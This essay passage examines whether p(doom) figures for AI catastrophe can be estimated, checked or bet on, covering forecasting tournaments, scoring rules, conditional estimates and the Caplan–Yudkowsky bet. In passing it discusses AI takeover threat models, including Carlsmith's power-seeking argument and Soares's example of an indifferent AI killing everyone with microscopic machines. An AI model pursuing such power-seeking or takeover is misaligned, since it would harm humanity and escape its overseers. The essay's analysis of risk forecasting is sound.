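Yudkowsky has also tried talking about changes in risk without mentioning its level. When a reader blamed one of his essays for the fashion for p(doom), he replied that the essay was about fighting for changes in log-odds and never gave an absolute number. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. A safety measure that halves the odds of catastrophe always lowers the log-odds by the same amount, but it lowers a probability of 50% to 33% and a probability of 2% to about 1%. Anyone deciding how much to pay for the measure therefore also needs to know the starting probability.

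Some people prefer not to give a figure, at least in public. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda declined to give his p(doom) in an interview, saying he wasn't particularly confident in his answer and that the habit of asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. *Stop talking about p(doom)* advises people who address a general audience to keep to phrases such as "It's risky". Such phrases avoid a philosophical argument about probability, but they have the same problem Kent found with "serious possibility", which people understood to mean different probabilities.

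The post that reproduces Yudkowsky's thread is milder. It recommends giving ranges rather than single values, and at least separating the risk "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques" from the risk all things considered. One commenter warned that this could backfire. Techniques will have changed by the time developers build superintelligence, so the conditional number could greatly overstate the danger. And somebody will quote it as a forecast of where the world is heading, because the condition is as easily lost in retelling as Hubinger's deadline.

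### Narayanan and Kapoor on where the numbers come from

The most thorough case against using these numbers comes from two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction, but not to academics making them or companies using them privately. They also don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and largely agree with Alexander on that point. They argue that a government that restricts the open release of AI models burdens people who may reasonably doubt the danger, and so owes them an explanation. It can't give one unless the forecaster can explain where the number came from. They know of three ways to do that, and they think all three fail for AI.

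One way to arrive at a probability is induction, or counting past cases. In 1662 John Graunt used London's parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* contrasts p(doom) with his figure, which anyone with the same records could recalculate. Forecasters call the set of past cases a reference class, and they can often find a rough one even for events that look unique. Tetlock points out that although Greece had never left the euro, countries had withdrawn from international agreements and forced currency conversions before.

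To estimate the probability of extinction by AI, people have used the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They admit that the difference from Tetlock's examples is one of degree.

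A probability can also be deduced from a theory. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit Earth, though they have never seen one wipe out a civilisation, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how frequency falls as energy rises. They can then use nuclear test data and some physics to work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. With AI, the unknowns are technical progress and governance, and nobody has equations for those. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it would need as much as the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor think that assumption is far shakier than anything in the asteroid model, and it has no bearing on whether people would keep control.

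That leaves subjective judgement. The essay's main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments) spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, with the middle half of answers between 0.25% and 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three quarters of them gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the sort of speculation anyone might offer. One example was that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, and accidentally wipe out humanity.

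These objections apply equally to conditional estimates. There are no past races to superintelligence from which to calculate how often they cause extinction, and no theory gives the chance that one would end badly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the tournament's forecasters especially lacked quantitative models when they considered how likely bad outcomes were once powerful AI existed. Many critics of p(doom) want to replace it with that conditional estimate. Assuming that there will be a race removes the uncertainty about politics but not about whether people can control the result, which is probably harder to estimate.

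Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record on elections is no evidence of skill at forecasting something as different as AI catastrophe, and that even a very long record might not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always reports the true probability. The second does the same, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic scoring rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

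The numbers are so large because the two forecasters differ only on the 1% of events whose true chance is below 1%, and only slightly there, while luck makes scores vary a lot. But the calculation assumes that they answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck affects their scores equally wherever their forecasts match, and about a hundred thousand questions are enough. If the questions cover only events with a true chance below 1%, about a thousand will do. Around five of those events should happen, while the forecaster who never goes below 1% expects ten. A thousand such questions are a lot to collect, but insurers have records on that scale. So exaggeration of ordinary small risks can be detected, contrary to the essay's claim. The essay's other point is much harder to answer, because a forecaster who passed that test would still have shown nothing about AI.

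Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes forecasts upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens can never recover, so a forecaster with a range of estimates might report the top of it to be safe. A footnote in the essay gives a better explanation. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters expect to do best by reporting their real credence, which is the mean if they have a range in mind. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the risk is one in 10,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in ten. By the law of total probability, the forecaster's overall credence is the mean, about 1%, even though this looks inflated at a hundred times the value the forecaster thinks most likely.

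Their worry about who does the forecasting is harder to dismiss. People who fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety, and perhaps into forecasting, and in those circles a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause. Averaging doesn't help if most forecasters lean the same way. Conditional estimates have this problem too, since the same people would supply them.

People can also still misunderstand each other when they use numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say they would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using the term.

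Narayanan and Kapoor still think governments should use forecasts of milestones and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a relevant record. On extinction, they recommend policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. But they also say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares two conditional probabilities, the risk with restrictions and the risk without, and they have no reference class for either. A reader commenting on the essay made much the same objection and added that policies should also make sense if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor evidently have some view of how restrictions would change the risk, and it's hard to advise a government about a danger without a view of whether each option would increase or reduce it.

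Another reader objected that the condition can be hard to choose. For asteroids, the obvious choice is the risk if nobody does anything. This is more useful than the unconditional risk, which would be close to zero if people were certain to deflect any asteroid on course for Earth. A government that cancelled its deflection programme because of that figure would bring the danger back. Climate scientists can likewise describe a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, because it doesn't exist without human activity, and companies work on making their systems controllable anyway, since customers want products that follow instructions. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless for AI. But the objection seems to show only that "the risk with no mitigation" is too ill-defined to estimate, so a conditional estimate should name a particular policy, such as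 a licensing law.

### Reporting both

Anyone who thinks these numbers are worth having can publish both the conditional estimates and the overall probability. Suppose AI developers will either slow down (S) or race (R), and three people estimate the risk of catastrophe (D).

| | Risk if slowdown | Risk if race | Chance of slowdown | Total risk | Gap between race and slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
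| Anna | 2% | 20% | 50% | 11% | 18 points |
| Ben | 2% | 20% | 90% | 3.8% | 18 points |
| Carla | 10% | 12% | 50% | 11% | 2 points |

Ben's total, for example, is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%.

If all three published only their totals, Anna and Carla would seem to agree and Ben would seem much less worried. Yet Anna and Ben have the same view of AI. They differ only about politics. Suppose a government would accept the cost of a slowdown if it lowered the risk by at least five points. Anna and Ben would tell it to go ahead, and Carla would tell it not to bother. A campaign that made a slowdown ten points more likely would be worth 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 points to Anna and Ben and 0.2 points to Carla. (The true effect is smaller if slowdowns, like Alexander's pauses, are likelier in safer worlds.)

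Ben's total also shows how a low number can mislead. His estimate is 3.8% because he expects people to take the danger seriously. If a government took 3.8% to mean that a slowdown was unnecessary and let the race continue, the risk would be 20% by his estimates.

If Anna and Ben published only their conditional estimates, their forecasts would look identical, even though Anna thinks catastrophe is nearly three times as likely as Ben does. Someone who can't influence the race but has to plan around it, such as an official deciding how much to spend on emergency stores, needs to know which of them is right about the total probability, and can't work that out from the conditional estimates alone.

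The full set of estimates also lets readers predict how each person will react to news. If governments signed a binding agreement to slow down, Anna would fall from 11% to 2% and Ben from 3.8% to 2%, while Carla would barely move, to 10%. If talks collapsed and the race was certain, Anna and Ben would both be at 20% and Carla at 12%. Ben's estimate, originally the lowest of the three, would have risen more than fivefold without any change in his views about AI.

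The obvious drawback is length. Two scenarios need only two conditional estimates and one weight, because the other weight and the total follow from these. But five yes-or-no questions produce 32 combinations, and a complete report would need 32 conditional estimates and 31 weights. Nobody is going to publish that, so a speaker has to pick the one or two conditions that matter most and give the total alongside the conditional estimates.

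The list of scenarios may also be incomplete. Suppose Anna gives slowdown and race a 45% chance each and leaves 10% for futures she hasn't thought of. Her two scenarios contribute 9.9 percentage points to the total, and the other futures could add between 0 and 10 more. An all-things-considered number has to include a guess about that remainder. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a weakness, since no model can estimate the chance that it is wrong. They're right that it will be a guess, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the unknown futures carry no risk.

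A detailed scenario that shows, step by step, how a race leads to catastrophe lets readers see which step seems implausible and where somebody might intervene. Yudkowsky and Soares include such a story in their book, though Soares doesn't expect events to follow it. He told Raskin that he can predict the end but not the path. He gave Greenberg the example of a six-year-old playing chess against Magnus Carlsen, where anyone can predict the winner but few could predict the board just before the end. If he is right, each detailed story of an AI takeover is improbable by itself, and the danger comes from the number of such stories. Readers can't work out the total probability of a takeover from one story, and unless its author gives that story a probability, they can't tell whether the author thinks it likely.

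### Multiplying premises

Some unconditional numbers already come with conditional estimates. Ord's one in ten was the product of two factors. Others divide the argument into more steps. The standard example is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He begins with a general picture on which creating agents much more intelligent than people is "playing with fire", since agents with the wrong objectives would plausibly have reasons to seek power over humans. He then evaluates a more specific argument with six premises.

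To turn such an argument into a number, someone gives the first premise a probability, gives each later premise a probability on the supposition that all the earlier ones are true, and multiplies. For three premises A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

When an estimate multiplies the probabilities of several premises, a reader who disagrees about one of them can change it and recalculate, which nobody can do with a single figure such as 10%. But someone who is slightly too doubtful about every premise will get a result that is far too low. Six premises at 90% each give 53%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 60% give about 5%.

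People who think the risk is high suspect that this happens a lot. They argue that anyone who uses a chain of premises assumes that things go well by default and then lists everything that must go wrong. It is also hard to estimate each premise as if the earlier ones were true. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail, and the world is equally likely to be careful or careless. Each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing in a careful world and a 90% chance in a careless one. Each therefore has a 50% chance of failing at the outset, and multiplying the three chances gives 12.5%. But the first failure is strong evidence of a careless world. It raises the chance of a second failure to 82%, and two failures raise the chance of a third to 89%. The correct product is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36%, nearly three times as high.

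A single premise may also come true in many ways. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares argues that people trying to end the danger need an action that stops every other AI from destroying the world and also leaves the future in good hands, while an AI indifferent to humans has a much wider choice of less delicate actions. His example is microscopic machines that spread unnoticed into everyone's blood and then kill everyone at once. A forecaster who pictures one such plan and finds it far-fetched may give too low a probability to the premise that some plan would work.

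The method is still valid. The mistake in the safeguards example came from using unconditional probabilities where the formula calls for conditional ones. Someone who gets a low product can also still take the risk seriously. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, as quoted in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, combined his own probabilities and got 2.6% for extinction from misaligned AI. He rejected the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, but he still called 2.6% "totally fucking insane" and thought the world should do far more to prevent extinction.

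The same bias can work in the other direction. Someone could list six things that must go right for humanity to survive, give each a 70% chance, and conclude that survival has a 12% chance. Listing six things that must go wrong, at 70% each, would give catastrophe a 12% chance. A person who finds both lists reasonable has made a mistake, because the two results should add up to 100%. One way to look for the mistake is to write down a single overall probability before starting either list, then see which product is further from it.

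## Whether a catastrophe probability can be checked

Defenders say that people who state a probability can be held accountable for it, because anyone can compare it with what happened once the deadline passes. This is true of rain forecasts, but for a forecast of an AI catastrophe the comparison usually shows very little, and nobody could make it after human extinction.

### One forecast each

Suppose Anna's 11%, rounded to 10%, is her probability of a catastrophe by 2100, and another forecaster, Dev, says 1%. If the century ends without a catastrophe, Dev will have given that outcome a 99% chance and Anna a 90% chance, so the evidence favours Dev by 0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1 to 1. Someone who had thought them equally likely to be the better forecaster would then favour Dev by about 52 to 48. If a catastrophe happens and people survive it, the evidence favours Anna by 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 to 1.

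The Brier score and the logarithmic score give similar results, and lower is better on both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| | Anna (10%) | Dev (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no catastrophe | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score, catastrophe | 0.81 | 0.98 |
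| Logarithmic score, no catastrophe | 0.105 | 0.010 |
| Logarithmic score, catastrophe | 2.30 | 4.61 |

The Brier and logarithmic scoring rules differ most on tiny probabilities. If a catastrophe happens, someone who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and someone who said 0.01% gets 0.9998, though the second person thought it a hundred times less likely. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. For this reason, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) recommend the logarithmic rule in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for forecasting tournaments on such risks. They reject a proposal to punish forecasters more for underestimating a risk to humanity than for overestimating it. That would reward exaggeration, even though underestimating may well be the worse mistake. They would rather have honest forecasts and let governments decide how cautious to be.

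A century without catastrophe would be much stronger evidence against a higher number. If Anna had said 95%, it would favour Dev by about 20 to 1. A nearer deadline also helps, because people get the answer while it is still useful. Christiano gave a 15% chance of an irreversible loss of control within three years. If that doesn't happen, the evidence will favour someone who said 1% by 0.99 / 0.85, or about 1.2 to 1, and readers will know by 2029. So people can be held to account for their numbers if they think catastrophe is nearly certain and close, but someone like Ord, who says one in ten over a century, risks very little.

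If Anna and Dev disagreed in the same way about 24 unrelated catastrophes and none happened, the evidence would favour Dev by about 10 to 1, but there is only one future of AI to observe. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, describe this objection fairly while replying to the risk theorist Nassim Taleb, who had called superforecasting a masquerade. Critics like Taleb say it may take centuries to discover who is well calibrated about rare disasters, and that nobody will ever know how lucky the world was to avoid a third world war. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers concede that superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that experts had judged to be between 10% and 90% likely, and that nobody had tested whether their skill extends to much rarer events. They reply that choosing which disasters to prepare for already relies on probabilities, which is a reason to want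 better numbers but doesn't provide a way to check them.

### When nobody is left to keep score

Extinction creates a worse problem than missing data. Suppose a forecaster's real credence is q and they report p. The Brier score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p = q, so the rule is proper. If the event is extinction, though, nobody will ever apply the first term. The forecaster only has to worry about (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = 0. Someone who cared about nothing but their score would say 0% whatever they believed, and the logarithmic rule would reward the same answer.

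Anna could therefore be exactly right that the risk is 10% and still score worse than Dev in every future where anyone compares them. If a community gives more weight to forecasters with good records on extinction, it will gradually favor those who give the lowest probabilities, whether or not they are right.

Many outcomes that people call doom would leave survivors. Ord's definition includes futures in which an AI takes control and keeps humans alive, and Christiano's "irreversible" loss of control might too. Survivors may still struggle to score these predictions, because they could take decades to agree that the loss of control was permanent and may not be free to say so. A pandemic designed with AI that killed a tenth of humanity would be much easier to score, so a speaker who wants to be accountable could give a separate probability for a disaster of that kind. That wouldn't test their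 extinction estimate, because someone might expect terrible accidents that humanity survives, or no serious harm at all until a sudden takeover.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

There is some evidence on how well people forecast over decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored predictions that Tetlock had collected from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. He had asked both groups how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and had also asked the 1997 group about changes to national borders.

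Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast it better than everyone else, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They also beat a formula that gave every country the average rate at which countries acquired nuclear weapons, even though nobody could have known that rate in advance. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Forecasts on both subjects got worse the further ahead they reached, and the error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders.

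This refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead, but it is much less encouraging about AI. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, over what turned out to be a fairly calm period, and they say this favoured the forecasters.

The 1997 group also forecast the use of nuclear weapons in combat, and their results are the closest real example of Anna and Dev's situation. Proliferation specialists gave it an 11% chance within 25 years, and the others gave it 18%. No country used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the specialists' average Brier score on these forecasts would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73. That one event would have made the specialists look like the worse forecasters, even though their reasoning was the same. The two groups' hundred-year forecasts were nearly identical, at 40%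 and 42%, and that question doesn't resolve until 2097.

### Checks that don't need the outcome

Since few people want to wait that long, defenders have looked for substitutes. The simplest is to check whether a person's probabilities are consistent. Extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100, and neither can be more likely than a broader category that includes it. People break rules like these surprisingly often. For example, when a question divides war by region, people sometimes give war in one region a higher chance than they gave war anywhere.

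It is harder to add up risk over time correctly. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one war in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^100 = 63.4%

Someone who adds the yearly risks will say 100%, and someone who averages them will say 1%. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave an event at least a 10% chance within five years raised their estimates too little for the longer periods. The proliferation specialists, who came closest to the formula, were also the most accurate on their subject, which suggests that coherence is somewhat related to accuracy.

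Anna's 10% by 2100 is equivalent to a steady risk of about 0.14% a year, or 1.4% over the next ten years. Suppose she tells an interviewer that the risk over the next ten years is 5%. If no catastrophe happens in that time, the risk over the following six decades is 1 − 0.90 / 0.95 = 5.3%, so she must think the danger falls sharply after the first decade. She may have a good reason, such as expecting people either to lose control of the first superhuman systems or to learn how to manage them. Her listeners can use this check to decide what to ask her, but not to establish that she's right, because estimates of 0.001% and 90% can both be coherent.

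A forecaster's revisions can also be checked for consistency. Consistent forecasters can't expect their probability to rise or fall on average, because it already averages over the credences they expect to have later. If a forecaster's probability rises a little after every new AI model, they are probably reacting too slowly, because they could have predicted the next rise. Large swings can be a sign of overreaction. If a forecaster starts at probability p and updates consistently, the squares of all their later revisions should add up, on average, to no more than p(1 − p). For Anna, who starts at 10%, that limit is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or nine moves of ten points each. If she went from 10% to 30%, back to 10% and up to 30% again, her total would be 0.12. One such total could be due to bad luck or a response to real danger, but a group of forecasters who all had totals like this would be overreacting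 to the news.

Both checks require a person to answer the same question every time and to round less coarsely than Ord did. Christiano did not meet the first requirement, because he answered different questions in September and November.

Readers can apply the same checks to conditional estimates. If someone also publishes scenario weights and a total, readers can test whether the total equals the estimates' weighted sum. This is another argument for publishing the total alongside the conditional estimates.

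### Near-term questions

Another substitute is to judge people on questions that resolve sooner. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock want forecasters to look for the near-term events that would most change their estimates of catastrophe. They score each event by taking the difference between the average estimate if it happens and the average if it doesn't, then dividing by the typical spread of estimates in each case. One of their examples from 2022 asked whether AI would score above 70% on a set of programming problems by 2030. If the average estimate of catastrophe were 13% after a "yes" and 1% after a "no", with a standard deviation of 4 points each time, the question would score 12 / 4 = 3. Their example of a useless question is whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, which would score about zero. The score depends entirely on the forecasters' opinions, so a bad question can still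 score well if they are all wrong about the warning signs.

The best test so far of whether near-term accuracy helps in checking catastrophe probabilities comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose extinction estimates Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* graded the tournament's 169 participants on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by the middle of that year. Those 38 covered subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology.

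Both superforecasters and subject experts badly underestimated AI. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The results come from the institute's own summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
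|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each result favours the experts by between 2.2 and 3.7 to 1. If the four were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. The real figure is much lower because general progress in AI affects all four. But even the weakest result is better evidence about who forecasts AI well than a century without catastrophe would be about Anna and Dev.

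Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, especially the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million, and the experts' was 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Neither did better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute thinks this is partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. Dev would have done well on the unlikely events by answering 1% every time.

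The most important finding for p(doom) is that the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. There were only 38 questions, and some were easy, so luck could be hiding a real connection. For now, nobody can use these records to decide between someone who gives extinction a 0.4% chance and someone who gives it 3%.

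The AI questions can also test only part of a catastrophe probability. Ord's estimate multiplied the chance of superhuman AI by the chance that it goes wrong. The benchmark results are evidence about the first factor, and superforecasters who had put a low probability on rapid progress should probably raise it. A mathematics test gives almost no evidence about the second, which depends on how hard such systems would be to control.

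More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the evidence will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1 again (0.99 / 0.91).

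AI systems could make it much easier to collect long forecasting records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, one system now ranks above superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. If a system answered thousands of questions, researchers could quickly check whether it exaggerates ordinary small risks, but not whether it is right about extinction.

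### Predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring grades forecasters against other forecasters, so their predictions can be scored without waiting for the outcome. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, the answer people settle on when they have to coordinate without talking.

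Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other could settle on more than one answer. Suppose three people forecast how many will die in pandemics over the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious research. Anyone who then changes their answer alone loses the prize. Karger and colleagues solve this by supposing that everyone knows at least one participant will always do the research, and that careful research leads people to the same answer. The other two then have to do the research as well to win.

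Researchers tested the method, which rewards people for predicting other people's forecasts, on 1,284 participants. Each answered ten questions on topics such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. The outcomes would be known within a month, so the researchers could check the forecasts. One group could win prizes for being close to the truth, another for being close to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group could win prizes only at random. The first two groups were equally accurate in their central estimates, and both beat the control group. When the researchers also graded the ranges people gave, the group rewarded for the truth did slightly better. So rewarding people for predicting other people's forecasts reduced accuracy only slightly on questions where everyone could look up much the same information.

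In the summer of 2020, the researchers tried the method on questions nobody could resolve. Two teams of about a dozen top forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next, and how much each of 13 policies would reduce the toll if the government introduced it immediately. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of the death toll were far too low. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual number was almost 379,000. They forecast about 110,000 deaths for 2021, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

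The method can also reward people for hiding what they believe. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was only about 15%. With AI the temptation could be much greater. A participant who thinks the risk is 20%, but expects the other team to say 0.4%, will earn more by saying 0.4%. Someone with private evidence has the same incentive to ignore it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams whose members share information, so that little of it stays private. They also argue that people shouldn't expect bias from forecasters with strong records. That assumes a strong record on short-term questions indicates good judgement about extinction, but the 2025 follow-up found no connection between the two.

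Published forecasts weaken reciprocal scoring further, because the method works best when participants can't easily guess the other team's answer without doing the research. Anyone who has read about the 2022 tournament already knows roughly what superforecasters say about AI extinction, so they could copy the old median and expect the other team to do the same. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock admit that agreement between teams may only reflect a shared misconception. Reciprocal scoring is a good way to make people think harder about a number, and it may reduce careless errors, but it can't show whether a consensus is well founded.

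### Conditional forecasts and scenarios

Conditional estimates of extinction are no easier to check than unconditional ones, and they add a problem because only one of the conditions can occur. Anna gave catastrophe a 2% chance if developers slow down and 20% if they race. Nobody can score her forecast for the path developers don't take, so nobody will observe the 18-point gap between the two, which is what a government most wants to know.

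A conditional forecast isn't easy to judge even when its condition is met. Carla put the chance of catastrophe given a race at 12%, and Anna put it at 20%. If the race happens and ends safely, the evidence favours Carla by 0.88 / 0.80, which is again 1.1 to 1.

As with Alexander's pauses, even a complete record of scored conditional forecasts might not show what a policy does. In an example from Karger, Monrad and colleagues, a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives might still predict more deaths under a mask mandate, because governments are more likely to act when an epidemic is bad. The researchers avoided this problem by asking what would happen if a policy began immediately with everything else unchanged. This is the right question for a government, but the government didn't adopt the 13 policies on those terms, so nobody could score the answers. The researchers could only compare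 them with later studies. Those studies supported the forecasters' view that banning large gatherings did little, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked highest.

The same choice arises with AI. If governments agree to a pause, people can partly score an earlier estimate of "the risk if governments agree to a pause", but that estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the pause. An estimate of "the risk if a pause began tomorrow" does isolate it, but nobody will ever be able to check that estimate. A government choosing a policy still needs conditional estimates, but they are no easier to check than an unconditional one.

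Conditional forecasts are easier to check when they concern nearer and more ordinary events. Someone could estimate the chance that AI companies will report more safety incidents next year if a law requires them to disclose such incidents. If the law passes, people can score the forecast within a couple of years. A forecaster who made a hundred of these could build a decent record even if most of the conditions were never met. An unconditional forecast with a date is still easier to check, because it doesn't depend on a condition being met.

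The scenario weights may be the most checkable part of the estimate. Anna and Ben agreed about the risk on each path and disagreed only about whether a slowdown was 50% or 90% likely. If they had published only their totals, 11% and 3.8%, a century without catastrophe would favour Ben by just 1.08 to 1. With the weights published, a slowdown would favour Ben by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 to 1, and a race would favour Anna by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 to 1. Breaking a total into parts can separate out a political forecast that people will be able to score within a few years, although the chance of extinction remains as hard to check as before.

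A scenario without a probability is the hardest format to check. If events go differently, its author can say that it was only one possibility. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes repeatedly running into this problem in an attempt to learn from old forecasts. One from 1964 predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it's unclear what would count. Others were precise enough to mark right or wrong, such as a 1972 prediction that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but the forecasters had rarely said how confident they were. Someone who gets half their predictions right has done badly if they were 90% sure of each, and about as well as they expected if they were 50% sure. Dated, measurable steps can make a scenario precise enough to check, but its author also has to put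 a probability on those steps for readers to judge whether the author's confidence was justified.

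## Whether people can bet on catastrophe

Defenders of a single number also say it lets people bet. Suppose Anna gives a catastrophe by 2100 a 10% chance and Dev gives it 1%. They consider a bet in which Anna pays Dev $5 if the century ends safely and Dev pays Anna $95 if it doesn't. Anna expects to gain 0.1 × $95 − 0.9 × $5 = $5, and Dev expects to gain 0.99 × $5 − 0.01 × $95 = $4, so both should want the bet. But if the catastrophe is human extinction, Anna will never collect. She can only lose $5, so she should refuse the bet however worried she is.

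### Paying the pessimist first

The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay upfront. The worried person can spend the money while there is still time, and pays back more if the world survives. The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017, and published the terms in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so the bet covers much less than Ord's definition of existential catastrophe. For example, Yudkowsky would still owe the money if an AI took over but kept a few people alive.

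To see what the bet says about Yudkowsky's beliefs, let p be his probability that he never has to repay because the world has ended. Let r be his real discount rate, the yearly return after inflation that makes him indifferent between money now and money later. Then $200 in 13 years is worth $200 / (1 + r)^13 today, and he breaks even when

100 = (1 − p) × 200 / (1 + r)^13

which gives

p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

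He gains on average if his probability is higher than this. The table shows the break-even probability at several discount rates, and what it would be if the same doubling took four years.

| Real discount rate | Repay double after 13 years | Repay double after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 27% | 44% |
| 5% | 6% | 39% |
| 10% | Worth taking at any probability | 27% |

An observer who doesn't know Yudkowsky's discount rate learns very little from the bet about how likely he thought extinction was. Yudkowsky could have accepted because he thought extinction was more likely than not, or because he gave it a 10% chance and needed cash. Caplan called the wager mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his money in 13 years without it.

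The option of borrowing makes the bet even harder to interpret. A bank that lent $100 at a real rate of 3% would want about $147 back in 2030, and it couldn't collect after human extinction any more than Caplan could. Anyone who can borrow on those terms should prefer the bank, whatever they think of AI. So a person who takes the bet either can't borrow that cheaply or wants something besides the money. According to the bet's terms, Yudkowsky also hoped to exploit Caplan's habit of winning his bets by getting him to bet on the world's survival. With only $100 at stake, a motive like that could easily outweigh the extra money he would owe by betting instead of borrowing.

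### Later bets

In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026), Caplan says that nobody else tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colbourn accepted it that year. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. This bet is better evidence of the bettor's probability of catastrophe than Yudkowsky's because it lasts less than four years, so discounting affects it less. If Colbourn discounts at 5% and cares only about the money, he must think extinction by 2030 is at least 39% likely.

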